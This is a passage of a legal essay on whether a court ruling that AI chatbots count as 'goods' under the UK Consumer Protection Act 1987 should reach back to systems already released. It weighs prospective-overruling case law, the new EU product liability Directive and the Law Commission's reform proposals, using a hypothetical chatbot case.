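UK judges have often applied a new duty to an injury that had already happened, as the Lords did for the boy in Herrington. Burrows also mentions Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board, in which the Supreme Court in 2015 overruled a 1985 decision about what doctors must tell patients. The court applied the new rule to advice a doctor had given before a birth in 1999.

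New Zealand's Supreme Court considered a prospective-only ruling more directly when it abolished lawyers' immunity from negligence claims over court work. Mr and Mrs Lai were suing their solicitors, Chamberlains, over acknowledgements the firm had made to a judge before a consent order ended an earlier case. The claim did not involve bodily injury, for which New Zealand has a separate statutory scheme. The firm, the Law Society and the Bar Association argued that if the court abolished the immunity, it should do so only for the future, which would have preserved the firm's defence.

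In *Chamberlains v Lai*, Elias, Gault and colleagues (2006), three of the five judges who heard the case, refused to limit the abolition of lawyers' immunity to future cases. They found it unnecessary to decide whether the court had the power to do so, because they had no evidence of hardship and no information that abolition would upset expectations badly enough to justify a future-only ruling. An Australian review had found little sign of a flood of claims, or of a damaging rise in insurance premiums, after the House of Lords abolished the English immunity in 2000. Lawyers had also known for years that the limits of the immunity were unclear and that people doubted it.

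A developer in Larkspur's position should expect the same demand for evidence. It would need to show a court how many claims it faced, what they would cost, and perhaps what insurance it could have bought. A general warning about the future of the industry would probably not be enough.

### Lead paint in Wisconsin

American courts have reached much further back. Steven Thomas was a toddler in the early 1990s when, on his account, he swallowed lead from old paint in two Milwaukee houses, built in 1900 and 1905. A medical expert said the damage to his cognitive abilities was permanent. Insurers for two of his landlords paid him about $324,000 in total, and he also sued the companies that had made white lead carbonate, the main lead pigment in house paint. But the paint could have dated from any time before the federal ban in 1978, and Thomas couldn't show whose pigment it was, which would ordinarily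 have ended his claim.

In 2005 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let Thomas continue his suit. Butler (2005), in *Thomas Ex Rel. Gramling v. Mallett*, wrote for the majority that the case was similar enough to Collins v Eli Lilly to use the same "risk-contribution" theory. Collins was a 1984 decision about a pregnancy drug whose makers the injured daughters could not identify. Thomas still had to prove that white lead carbonate had harmed him, but he then had to show only that a company had made or marketed it at some time while the houses stood. The company had to prove that it was not selling the pigment at the relevant time or in that area, and it lost the point if the records no longer existed. A dissenting judge, quoted in National Review, complained of liability for "conduct that may have occurred over 100 years ago".

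The manufacturers argued that this was unconstitutional because it attached severe and unexpected consequences to conduct that had ended long before. Butler's court did not decide the question. According to a passage reproduced by Bexis (2014), a blogger who writes from the defence side, the court said the constitutional issues "are not ripe" because the case had yet to go to trial. The jury later found that Thomas had not proved that the pigment caused his injuries, so it never had to apply the new theory.

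A federal appeals court considered the constitutional question in a suit by Ernest Gibson, whose family moved into a 1919 house in Milwaukee in 1997. One of the companies he sued had stopped making the pigment in 1924. The trial judge threw out the claim, holding that it violated due process to impose severe liability that the companies could not have anticipated for such old conduct. Writing for a three-judge panel, Chang (2014) reversed that decision in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co*. He held that courts may apply a new common law rule to past conduct unless the rule is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of the law expressed before that conduct. He said Thomas passed this test because it built on Collins, which had been Wisconsin law for twenty years.

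This last step is unconvincing because Collins dates from 1984, six years after the ban, too late to warn anyone selling the pigment for house paint. Chang's argument from the companies' own conduct was better, since the Wisconsin court believed they knew, or should have known, how dangerous the pigment was. He also asked only whether the rule was so irrational that the Constitution forbade it. His decision therefore shows that the US Constitution leaves state courts a great deal of discretion, but not that they should use all of it.

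The comparison with AI is imperfect, and some of the differences favour AI companies while others favour claimants. The pigment makers had always been subject to negligence law, and Thomas changed only how a victim could prove who was responsible. A new reading of the 1987 Act would impose liability without fault on companies that thought they had no such liability. But Larkspur would be easy to identify, and it would be answering for something it did only three years before the judgment.

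### How the US Supreme Court changed course

Beswick (2020) recounts in *Skirmishes over Non-Retroactivity Doctrine at the Supreme Court* how future-only rulings became prominent in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. Under the test from *Chevron Oil*, judges could decide whether a new rule should apply to past events by weighing a claimant's rights against other people's reliance on the old law.

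Problems with the test emerged after the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that states could not tax the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting the pensions of retired state employees. Virginia and 21 other states had similar tax systems. *Harper and Its Aftermath*, a law journal article, cites an estimate that refunds across the country would exceed $2 billion, and Virginia's estimate that its own share would be about $440 million. Virginia's courts relied on Chevron Oil to refuse refunds for earlier years.

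In 1993 the Supreme Court reversed them in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a majority of five on this point, holding that once the Court has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open on direct review, even if the events happened before the ruling. This rules out selective prospective rulings. The opinion's wording leaves a little room for a purely prospective ruling, but Beswick describes the Court's case law on the subject as practically dormant from the mid-1990s until disagreements resurfaced around 2020.

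The change didn't always help claimants. Two years before Harper, the Court set a shorter time limit for securities fraud claims and applied it to the investors in that case. The Fifth Circuit (1993), a federal appeals court, describes how a trial court then had to dismiss another pending claim.

Harper also left state courts to work out the remedy under state law. One lawyer told American Banker that this was better for Virginia and the others than an order to "make full refunds tomorrow". A court can ease the effect of a ruling this way in a tax dispute, because a state may have more than one lawful way to correct unequal treatment. It would be harder in a case about a child's liver damage, where the court can only award compensation or refuse it.

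The most important limit on Harper for AI is that it covers only federal law. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so a state court that decided a chatbot was a "product" could apply that decision only to later cases if its state's law allowed.

### Liability nobody budgeted for

The most serious objection to retrospective effect is that it could ruin companies that had no chance to prepare. Larkspur gave its chatbot away in 2025 without setting money aside for strict liability claims. In 2028 it can improve its product, but it can't insure itself for 2025. If millions of people used the chatbot, even a rare mistake could produce many claims, and if Larkspur went bankrupt, some of the injured would go unpaid. Beswick (2020), in *Retroactive Rights of Action*, observes that courts tend to favour future-only rulings where the fiscal or administrative consequences would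 be large.

Beswick replies that people exaggerate the danger and that the law already has ways to contain it. He notes that English courts have upheld "colossal" claims for the return of tax without disastrous results. But those claims were against the state, which can raise taxes. The New Zealand judges' evidence about insurance premiums is more relevant, although it concerns a profession that was already insured for much of its other work.

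Time limits are the main safeguard. An injured adult in England normally has three years to sue, and under the 1987 Act any claim ends ten years after supply. Gibson, whose case reached federal court in 2007, could not have used such an Act against companies that had stopped selling the pigment decades earlier. These limits protect old industries well, but they would do much less for Larkspur, whose chatbot would be only three years old when the court ruled, so hardly anyone hurt by it would be too late to sue. For an injured child, the three years do not start until the age of eighteen. Under the ten-year limit, claims over a copy supplied in 2025 would still end in 2035.

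A court that finds the consequences of changing the law intolerable can also leave it as it is, as the Canadian judges did in Final Note. This makes sense for a rule that judges invented. It fits less well with the argument that a statute has meant the same thing all along, because a court that believes "goods" includes software can hardly say otherwise to spare developers the expense. Leaving the law alone would also be worse for future victims than a future-only ruling, since even a child injured in 2035 would have no strict liability claim.

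If neither safeguard is enough, Beswick would have the legislature step in. In 2014 a New Zealand tribunal found that for 17 years the government had been paying benefits from the wrong date, which cost each recipient one day's benefit. Correcting the error would have cost about $6 million for each year. Parliament changed the law retroactively, and the recipients got nothing. Beswick admits that many people found this unsavoury, but would rather have politicians take the blame than judges.

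Wisconsin's legislature abolished the risk-contribution theory in 2011 and, the ABA Journal reports, passed another law in 2013 to make the change retroactive. Chang held that the state constitution protected Gibson's existing claim from the new law, so the legislature could not undo the judges' change to the consequences of old paint sales. The Wisconsin Supreme Court split three to three on the same question, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

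## The case for applying a new reading only to future deployments

In 1823 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham complained that judges made law for people as a man makes law for his dog, by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then punishing it. The dog may behave better next time, but it had no rule to obey the first time. A developer in Larkspur's position could make much the same complaint about a 2028 ruling on a chatbot it released in 2025.

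Wall (2007), in *Prospective Overruling*, a law dissertation from the University of Otago in New Zealand, opens with Bentham's complaint and develops it into a detailed case for future-only rulings. Wall defines retrospective law as law that attaches new consequences to events that happened before the law existed. Such law harms people because they cannot plan around it, and they need to know in advance how the state will use its power over them. Following Raz, Wall holds that a law must be able to guide conduct.

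In 1675 Lord Chancellor Nottingham said that people who acted on an opinion that had long passed for law "are to be protected", even if a later decision went the other way. He was speaking of Chancery, a separate court that could soften the strict common law, so his remark was never a general rule. But it suggests that concern for people who relied on the old understanding did not come to England only from America.

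### Should judges have more power over the past than Parliament?

Philip Joseph, who wrote a textbook on New Zealand constitutional law, goes further than Wall. He holds that "legal change should be prospective" as a general rule, not only in special and deserving cases (quoted in Beswick, 2021, *Prospective Overruling Offends the Rule of Law*). If Parliament amended the 1987 Act to cover AI, judges would presume that the amendment did not apply retrospectively unless Parliament said so. Joseph sees no reason to presume otherwise when a judge makes the same change.

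The traditional answer is that judges only declare the law. Wall quotes Lord Reid, who mocked this theory as the belief that the common law lies hidden in an Aladdin's cave and that judges receive the password on appointment. Lord Browne-Wilkinson also called the theory a fairy tale, but observed that the retrospective effect of judgments, which derives from it, had survived. Wall argues that if judges no longer believe the theory, they should not keep accepting its consequences without question.

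The argument is weaker when a court interprets a statute for the first time, because Wall was writing about courts that overturn their own precedents. A judge who reads "goods" in the 1987 Act to include software can say more plausibly that Parliament made the rule and the court has only explained it. Larkspur's best reply is that the wording supports either answer, so the judge has to choose between them partly on policy grounds. If good lawyers could still argue both sides in 2028, the company could hardly have determined the answer from the wording in 2025.

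Joseph's proposal would also be hard to apply as a general practice because, as Beswick points out, the parties would constantly argue about whether a judgment had made new law and which past events it governed. Most supporters of future-only rulings avoid this problem by reserving them for cases in which people had good reason to rely on the old law.

### Reasonable reliance

Andrew Nicol's test, from his 1976 article, is whether "a reasonable man would have relied on the case in question". Under this test of constructive reliance, a company would not have to prove that its directors had ever thought about the 1987 Act, and every developer who released a chatbot in 2025 would be in the same position. If the court required actual reliance, the law applied to each developer would depend on whether it had consulted a lawyer.

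Wall also looks for justified reliance, but considers why the court is changing the law as well. If the court simply prefers a different answer to the one an earlier court gave on the same arguments, nobody could have predicted the change, so reliance on the earlier decision was probably reasonable. But if the court is responding to changed circumstances, or to developments in neighbouring areas of law, these may already have put people on notice.

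This leaves Larkspur with an awkward choice. If the court says that software has become "goods" because people now depend on it as they once depended on appliances, it relies on a change that AI companies saw happening and helped cause. If the court says that the word has covered software since 1987, there is no new reason for changing the reading, and Wall's test favours the company. But that reasoning also best supports the family's claim that the Act protected their child all along.

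Both tests assume an earlier decision to rely on, but no court has ruled that the Act excludes AI, so a developer would have to extend the tests to cover a common understanding among lawyers. Lord Nicholls's remark in the House of Lords that people conduct their affairs "on the basis of what they understand the law to be" gives this some support, since that understanding need not come from a judgment. His remark leaves open how settled the understanding among lawyers was.

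### Lord Hope and the barristers

Barristers had much firmer grounds for relying on existing law than AI developers do. In Rondel v Worsley, in the late 1960s, the House of Lords confirmed that clients could not sue barristers for negligent work in court. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2006) recounts that the Lords removed this immunity in Arthur JS Hall v Simons in 2000, unanimously for civil cases and by a majority for criminal ones. The lawyers' conduct in those appeals dated from 1991, when the immunity was still taken for granted.

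Lord Hope, the only judge to favour a future-only ruling, thought that ending the immunity in civil cases only from the date of the judgment was "a legitimate exercise" of the House's judicial function. His proposal would not have harmed the claimants in those appeals, because the ruling on immunity did not affect the outcome. Larkspur's request would be more drastic, because a future-only ruling would defeat the family's claim under the Act.

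The majority's approach later worked against a client. New Law Journal's *Counsel—Negligence—Immunity* (2007) reports on a woman tried for dishonesty in October 1995. On the facts the court assumed, the judge privately told her barristers that she would not go straight to prison if she pleaded guilty. They did not tell her, and she was convicted and given a three-year sentence. She sued them in 2006, arguing that the six-year time limit ran from the Lords' ruling in July 2000 because she could not have sued earlier.

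Mr Justice Lloyd Jones held that the claim was too late. Because the Lords had applied their ruling to conduct in 1991, barristers had no immunity in 1995 either, and the limitation period had been running since then. In effect, the claimant had a right to sue for nearly five years while any lawyer would have told her she had none. Retrospective effect can therefore hurt claimants as well as defendants. It did not decide this case, however, because the judge said he would have reached the same result even if the immunity had still existed in 1995. She also had more than a year to sue after the Lords' ruling.

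Wall's best English example is Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2), a 2001 House of Lords decision about wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls set out the steps a bank should take to make sure the wife had proper advice, and said they were "applicable to future transactions". For earlier loans, it would ordinarily be enough if the wife's solicitor had confirmed that they had explained the risks to her. Wall calls this pure prospective overruling "in all but name". His description is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Retroactivity and Restraint* that no English court has ever decided a case prospectively.

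Etridge may be more useful to AI developers as a model for negligence than as authority for a general power to make prospective-only rulings. A judge could say which safety tests a careful developer should run from now on, and ask less of a developer who released a model in 2025. Strict liability leaves less room for this, because it doesn't depend on how careful the producer was.

### When the court would otherwise change nothing

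A future-only ruling looks most attractive when the alternative is to leave a bad rule in place. Wall's example is the case of the Octavian, a ship that broke free of its moorings in a storm and damaged a beacon at Geelong, Victoria. Nobody on the ship's side was at fault. The harbour authority argued that the ship's side was liable anyway under Victoria's statute, but in 1914 the High Court of Australia had read a similar Queensland statute as requiring negligence or some other wrongdoing.

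In 1970 a majority of the High Court suspected that the 1914 reading was wrong but followed it. The reading had stood for more than fifty years, and the judges had no doubt that people had relied on it in business. They thought that changing the interpretation of a statute by court order "carries no premium", and that any reform should come from Parliament and apply only to the future.

Wall thinks the court should have corrected the reading for later accidents and decided the Octavian's case under the old one. The harbour authority would still have lost its claim for the beacon, but it could have recovered for the next damaged beacon without proving fault. Wall can also answer the objection that nobody will bring a test case if winning it brings no compensation. In a case like this, the claimant would have received nothing under the ordinary rule either, because the court would have refused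 to change the law.

The parallel with the 1987 Act is close because both disputes are about whether a statute imposes liability without fault. Judges who feared ruining the AI industry might read "goods" narrowly, which would leave people hurt in 2035 without a claim under the Act. The power to make a future-only ruling would let those judges adopt the reading they thought correct. But if they were willing to rule for the family in the ordinary way, limiting the ruling to future deployments would deny the child compensation.

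Some writers think courts can avoid the problem by giving a warning first. For example, a judge in a 2027 case might dismiss a claim on its facts but remark that software could well be goods, and a later court could then adopt that view. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, called this two-stage law-making. Wall objects that nobody would know what the law was between the two cases, and that the second ruling would still apply to events before the warning. A warning in 2027 would therefore not protect Larkspur's 2025 release.

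### Courts that have limited the past

The classic American case concerned freight charges in Montana. An earlier state decision let shippers recover the excess if regulators later found an approved railway rate unreasonable, and Sunburst Oil won a refund under it. The Montana Supreme Court then said the earlier decision was wrong, but did not apply its new view to charges already paid, so Sunburst kept its refund. The railway complained that it had lost money under a rule the court had just rejected.

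In Great Northern Railway v Sunburst (1932), the US Supreme Court left states to choose whether to overrule precedents prospectively. According to a case summary, *Former HL decision in Siebe Gorman overruled*, the Court held that the Constitution neither requires nor prohibits the practice. Sunburst therefore permits such rulings but doesn't explain when a court should make one.

Chevron Oil v Huson (1971) did supply a test, in a personal injury case. Gaines Huson hurt his back in 1965 while working on a drilling rig off the coast of Louisiana, and sued Chevron just over two years later. Courts at the time applied maritime law to such accidents, and under it his claim was not too late. While his case was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that state law applied instead, and Louisiana allowed only one year. The Court refused to apply that limit to Huson, after considering three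 factors:

- whether the ruling established a new principle, either by overruling clear precedent that people might have relied on, or by deciding an open question in a way that nothing had clearly foreshadowed
- whether retrospective effect would advance or hold back the purpose of the new rule
- whether retrospective effect would produce substantial injustice or hardship

The Supreme Court has since abandoned this approach for federal law, as Harper shows, but it remains a useful checklist. It suits AI better than Nicol's test in one respect, because it covers open questions as well as overruled precedents. However, a developer who cites it would be relying on a case in which the Court saved an injured worker's claim.

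In Europe, the leading case is Defrenne v Sabena (1976). Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant with the Belgian airline Sabena, earned less than male colleagues who did the same work. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community required equal pay, but many governments and employers thought workers could not enforce this directly in national courts. The European Court of Justice held that they could. The United Kingdom and Ireland had warned the Court about the cost to employers, and it barred claims for pay periods before its judgment, except by people who had already started proceedings. It gave weight to the European Commission's failure to take governments to court, which had reinforced the mistaken view of the law.

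Later European cases turned this into two conditions. The people affected must have acted in good faith, usually because there was real and objective uncertainty about what the law meant, and the ruling must threaten serious difficulties, which a large bill alone does not establish. Defrenne helps Larkspur most, because it protected employers who had paid too little while relying on a common understanding that no court had confirmed.

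Murphy v Attorney General, the Irish tax case, helps Larkspur less than it appears to. The court struck down rules that could tax a married couple more heavily than two single people on the same incomes, but it limited refunds. Lord Nicholls and Beswick both treat that limit as a kind of prospective ruling. O'Dell (2005), in *Change of Position; not Prospective Overruling*, calls Lord Nicholls's account "radically incomplete". By four to one, the judges denied that they had any power to strike down the tax only for the future. They limited refunds through the defence of change of position, which protects someone who has received money and altered their circumstances so much that it would be unfair to make them return it. O'Dell says the judges used Defrenne only as an analogy. If he is right, Murphy does not help Larkspur, because the family is seeking compensation for an injury, not a refund.

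### Decades of contract law

The industry's argument starts with how software companies have done business. In a paper published by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group in the United States, two lawyers say that for nearly fifty years disputes over software were "governed almost exclusively by contract law". Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a "liability wall" around software. Developers offer their products as is and disclaim liability in terms that customers cannot negotiate.

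In its strongest form, the argument is that companies set their prices according to the liability they expect. A developer that expects to owe its users only what the contract promises can charge very little or give the product away, and its insurer can set premiums on the same expectation. If a court later adds strict liability, neither can go back and charge more for 2025.

The argument is stronger for open-weight models. If Larkspur had published its 2025 model for anyone to download, copies would still be running on other people's machines after the judgment. The company could improve its next release, but it could not recall those copies or make their owners install a correction. By contrast, the developer of a hosted model can change it or switch it off the day after the ruling.

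These points explain why retrospective liability might be unfair, but the contract history is weaker evidence than it seems. It is mostly American. In Britain, producers have never been able to use contract terms to escape liability to injured people under the 1987 Act, so a software company there had to rely on its product falling outside the Act. A reader's comment below Ball's essay points out that contracts also do not settle the rights of people who never agreed to them, such as a bystander injured by a negligent developer's product. The child in the Larkspur case did not accept any terms either.

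The change also came with warning. The Washington Legal Foundation paper says that the campaign behind the American social media lawsuits probably began by 2020, and that a judicial panel brought the federal cases together in 2022 after petitions covering 84 of them. Ball, who wants to shield developers from much of this liability, concedes that "in all likelihood, tort liability already applies to AI systems" and that courts are still working out how. A British developer might not have learned much about the word "goods" from these American developments, but a company that sold worldwide would have found them hard to miss.

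Neither the lawyers nor Ball asks for a future-only ruling. The lawyers mainly predict more lawsuits, while Ball suggests protecting developers who meet agreed safety standards, or letting AI systems negotiate contracts that share the risk. Ball's stated concern is innovation. One of the two lawyers, Eric Alexander, leads a product liability team for the life sciences at a large law firm, and the lawyers admit in their paper that opinions on wider liability tend to depend on which side one's clients are on. Ball similarly notes that trial lawyers gain business when liability expands.

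AI companies with products already in use, and their investors and insurers, would gain most from a future-only ruling. A start-up that released its first model in 2029 might well oppose one, because it would face strict liability for that model while older rivals would not for the models they had already deployed. Joseph, Wall and Nicol have no obvious stake in the question, because they wrote long before anyone sold a chatbot like Larkspur's.

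### The tests applied to Larkspur

Suppose the Larkspur case reaches the UK Supreme Court, and the court holds in 2028 that the 1987 Act covers the chatbot. Neither foreign test would bind the court, and Re Spectrum Plus sets a higher threshold than either. But the two tests help separate the stronger parts of Larkspur's case from the weaker ones.

| Test | Condition | Result for the 2025 chatbot |
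|---|---|---|
| Chevron Oil | New principle, not clearly foreshadowed | Probably met |
| Chevron Oil | Retrospective effect would hold back the rule's purpose | Fails |
| Chevron Oil | Retrospective effect would cause substantial injustice | Needs evidence |
| EU | Good faith | Probably met, subject to the company's records |
| EU | Risk of serious difficulties | Needs evidence |

Larkspur has a strong argument that the reading is new. No court had decided the point when Larkspur released the chatbot, and even in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce leaned towards the opposite view. The American lawsuits pointed towards wider liability in general but did not clearly foreshadow this reading of a British statute.

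The second Chevron Oil factor is a serious problem for Larkspur. Part 1 of the Act exists to compensate people injured by defective products, and paying the family would directly serve that purpose. The statute in Huson's case was meant to help injured offshore workers, and cutting off his claim would have frustrated that purpose. Larkspur would be using the test that preserved Huson's claim to defeat the family's claim.

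To assess injustice, the court would have to compare Larkspur's loss with the family's. Larkspur would need evidence of hardship, which the New Zealand judges found missing in Chamberlains v Lai. That evidence would include how it had priced and insured the chatbot in 2025. The family could point to the child's liver damage and the difficulty of proving negligence. But unlike Huson, the child would not lose every remedy, because the negligence claim would remain.

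Under the EU test, the uncertainty about "goods" helps Larkspur show good faith. Internal emails could undo this, for example by showing that the company ignored a 2025 warning from its lawyers that the Act probably applied. Larkspur would find it harder to prove serious difficulties. Millions of people may have used the chatbot, but the Act compensates only those harmed by a defect, and there may be few of them. A court would want figures for the whole industry, and evidence of something worse than lower profits.

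Even if Larkspur met both EU conditions, it might still have to pay this family. The Court in Defrenne let people who had already started proceedings keep their claims, and the family sued before the ruling. A British court that followed Defrenne closely would protect the company only from people who had not yet sued.

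## The case for letting legislation set the date

On a third view, the court should decline the new reading altogether, so that it doesn't have to decide how far back the reading goes. If strict liability ought to cover AI, Parliament should amend the 1987 Act and specify which systems the amendment covers. The Larkspur family would then lose their strict liability claim in 2028, and developers would learn of any new rules from an Act that states when they take effect.

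Parliament set such a date when it introduced strict product liability in the 1987 Act. Nobody would be liable under Part 1 for a defect in a product that the producer had supplied before that Part came into force on 1 March 1988. Someone injured by an exploding kettle in 1990 could therefore claim under the Act if the manufacturer had supplied the kettle in 1989, but not if it had done so in 1987.

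### Lord Bingham's five situations

Lord Bingham, who became the senior Law Lord in 2000, listed five situations in which judges should be especially careful about developing the common law. Burrows summarises them in his lecture on precedent:

- people have reasonably arranged their affairs around a particular understanding of the law
- the reform calls for a detailed legislative code
- the question involves controversial social policy
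- the legislature is already considering the issue
- the issue is far removed from ordinary judicial experience

A ruling on the word "goods" would interpret a statute, so the list does not strictly apply. But Bingham's reasons for caution still matter if the judge has to choose between two defensible readings.

The need for a detailed code is probably the best reason to leave AI to Parliament. If a court held that software counts as goods, its ruling would not settle whether an online marketplace that distributed a chatbot is also liable, or whether users can claim for corrupted data. Nor would it help a claimant who cannot find the defect inside a model because the developer holds the evidence. The Law Commission has provisional proposals on each of these points, including a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional problems of proof. *Changes on the horizon*, a commentary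 by the law firm Freshfields, reports the Commission's view that the duties of businesses in the AI supply chain are "presently unclear".

But the family's case raises few of these questions, and a court could decide it without ruling on the liability of marketplaces. The Lords did much the same in Donoghue v Stevenson, leaving later judges to work out most of the modern law of negligence.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. The committee of MPs and peers called for immediate government action and described the government's approach as focused on growth. A judge who extended strict liability would be taking a side in this dispute.

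It is less clear that the legislature is "already considering" the matter. There are the committee's report, the Law Commission's consultation and a promise in the October 2026 budget to consult the following year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, but none of these is a bill. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, notes that the promise takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document and that the government has not said which department will lead the work. If a consultation were enough to stop judges from developing the law, ministers could prevent them from doing so for years by opening one.

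How much judicial experience matters depends on the claim. Judges often hear evidence about drug doses and injured children, and they don't need to understand how a language model works to see that the father received dangerous advice. They might have more trouble with an AI agent that damaged someone's property after a long series of actions, if the engineers disagreed about why.

### A refusal is also a ruling

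Even if the court wants to defer to Parliament, it can rarely avoid deciding whether the Act covers a chatbot once the family has asked. It might be able to dismiss the claim on another ground, such as that the chatbot was not defective. Otherwise, a judgment that "goods" excludes software would set a precedent with retrospective effect, just as a judgment the other way would. It would defeat the claims of people hurt years earlier who never had a chance to argue the point.

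Such a judgment would also let developers rely on a decision of the country's highest court instead of a common opinion among lawyers. Any later judge who wanted to include software would have to overrule that decision.

### Burrows's reply

Burrows thinks courts should adopt the reading of a statute they believe is correct, even though Parliament could act instead. He was discussing whether the Supreme Court should be more reluctant to overrule an earlier decision about the meaning of a statute than one about the common law. One reason for reluctance is that Parliament can easily amend a statute that the courts have misread. Burrows thinks this "puts the matter the wrong way round", because Parliament has little time and is unlikely to act on technical questions of law reform. If Parliament dislikes the courts' new reading, it can change the statute.

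Burrows's argument is stronger where no court has yet ruled, because judges then have no earlier decision to respect. But it assumes there is a correct reading to find. He also says that the Supreme Court should overrule a precedent only when it is clearly wrong, and should consider how much disruption the change would cause. A judge who found the arguments about "goods" evenly balanced could accept his view of Parliament and still hesitate.

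The history of product liability supports his view of Parliament. The Law Commission first reported on the subject in 1977, and Parliament passed the Consumer Protection Act ten years later, after a European directive required the government to legislate. In 2023, ministers raised the possibility of updating the law, but the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 did not reform strict liability.

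Litigation funding is a more recent example. Outside investors often pay for large lawsuits in return for a share of any compensation. In the PACCAR case in 2023, the Supreme Court held that such agreements fell within a statutory definition that funders had thought did not cover them. Many existing agreements did not meet the rules attached to that definition and so became unenforceable. The government later promised to change the law. More than three years after the judgment, Rose (2026), in *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits*, reported that the government still had no date for the change and was waiting for "a new legislative vehicle", meaning a bill that could include the reform.

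This supports the first half of Burrows's argument but undermines the second. If Parliament is too busy to extend a statute, it may also be too busy to correct a court that has extended it too far. Litigation funders have been waiting for a correction since 2023. AI developers could face the same delay and would have to pay claims in the meantime.

An error in either direction could therefore last for years. Developers wrongly held liable could at least change their future prices, insurance and products while they lobbied for an amendment, but if a court wrongly held that they were not liable, a child who had already suffered liver damage could only sue in negligence.

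### The European start date

The European Union has done what supporters of legislation recommend. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive on which Part 1 of the 1987 Act was based. The new Directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some open-weight models.

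The new Directive applies to products that a business places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026, regardless of when the injury occurs. "Placing on the market" means making a product available in the EU for the first time, whether or not anyone pays for it. The Directive would not cover a chatbot that Larkspur released in France in 2025, even if it hurt someone there in 2029, but it would cover a chatbot released in 2027 from its first day.

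A developer that followed the legislation would have had more than four years' notice of the new liability rules, which no judgment could have given it. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed that the rules apply 12 months after the Directive entered into force, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022). The final version allowed about twice as long. It entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

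Even so, the legislators made a mistake with the date. The original text applied the new rules to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while another article kept the old rules for products marketed before that day, so neither covered a product marketed on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, closed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

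Older products pose a harder problem, because the 1985 Directive still governs everything placed on the market before the changeover. It defines a product as "all movables" plus electricity, and does not mention software. The new Directive therefore leaves open whether an AI system released in 2025 was already a product under the old one. A German or French court might have to answer that question in 2030, and could refer it to the European Court of Justice. If that Court held that the old definition covered software, its ruling would normally apply to past events too, though it could make an exception, as it did in Defrenne.

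The old definition will matter for a long time, because the 1985 Directive has the same ten-year limit on claims as the 1987 Act. Claims over a product that reached the market just before the changeover can be brought until December 2036.

The Court's 2021 decision in Krone suggests that a claim like the Larkspur family's would be difficult under the old text. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish and to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on. Larkspur would say that its chatbot also gave bad advice. A claimant could answer that a newspaper only carries what a columnist has written, whereas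 a chatbot generates its answers, so a wrong dose is a failure of the chatbot itself.

Legislators could have prevented the argument by stating whether the old law covered software. The start date they chose protects developers from the new Directive but not from a new reading of the old one. The third position therefore works only if judges also decline to extend the old law to systems that the new law leaves out.

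### Northern Ireland

The United Kingdom left the EU before the new Directive existed, so Great Britain does not have to adopt it. But post-Brexit arrangements keep certain EU rules on goods in force in Northern Ireland. An early note by the law firm CMS said the new rules would "seemingly" apply there. After the Law Commission published its terms of reference, CMS's *Product Liability reform* said that Northern Ireland would adopt the Directive by 9 December 2026, and noted that the terms of reference did not mention this.

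If CMS is right, the law will soon differ within the United Kingdom. Suppose Larkspur releases a new chatbot in January 2027, and it gives the same dangerous advice to a family in Belfast and a family in Bristol. The Belfast family could rely on a law that names software as a product, while the Bristol family would have to persuade a judge that software is "goods" under the 1987 Act. Both families would have to argue from the older wording if the advice came from the chatbot Larkspur released in 2025.

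An English court might see this as a reason to adopt the new reading, since it would bring the law in Bristol closer to the law in Belfast. But a supporter of the third position would reply that Parliament knew about the European reform and has not yet chosen to copy it for Great Britain.

### The Law Commission's proposals

The reform that might close the gap in Great Britain is at an early stage. The Law Commission set out its terms of reference in December 2025, describing the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of technologies such as AI. Its public consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and will close on 14 January 2027. It expects to publish a final report with recommendations in late 2027.

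The Commission proposes broad changes. It would bring AI systems into the definition of a product and make more types of business potentially liable, including companies that store and dispatch goods for online sellers. It also proposes a new framework for psychiatric harm and would allow compensation for property used both for work and privately. Producers would keep their existing defences, with updates for digital products. The Act's ten-year limit would restart when a producer substantially modifies a product, which could matter a great deal for models that keep changing.

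The Law Commission's key proposals do not include a start date. This omission matters to anyone who wants legislation to decide how to treat AI systems already in use, because the same definition of "product" could apply only to systems released after the Act or to every system still causing harm. Consultees have until January to raise the point.

In any case, the Commission can only recommend. The government would have to accept its report, draft a bill and find time for it in Parliament. Even if this went unusually well, an Act would be unlikely to take effect before 2029. If Parliament then followed the precedent of 1988 and covered only products supplied after the start date, nobody hurt by a chatbot supplied in 2025 could use the new provisions.

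### Starting from the injury or the lawsuit

A legislature can base liability on the date of the harm instead of the date of release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, does this in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill for American states. The bill would make the most capable AI models products under state law and treat their developers as manufacturers. It would take effect 90 days after enactment and cover harm from then on, "regardless of when the frontier AI model at issue was developed or released".

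The case for this rule is that a developer who keeps a model available after the Act passes is choosing to continue. During the 90 days it can retest the model, buy insurance or withdraw it. Developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw copies that others hold, but the bill makes no general exception for them. The original developer is released from liability only if someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that alteration caused the harm.

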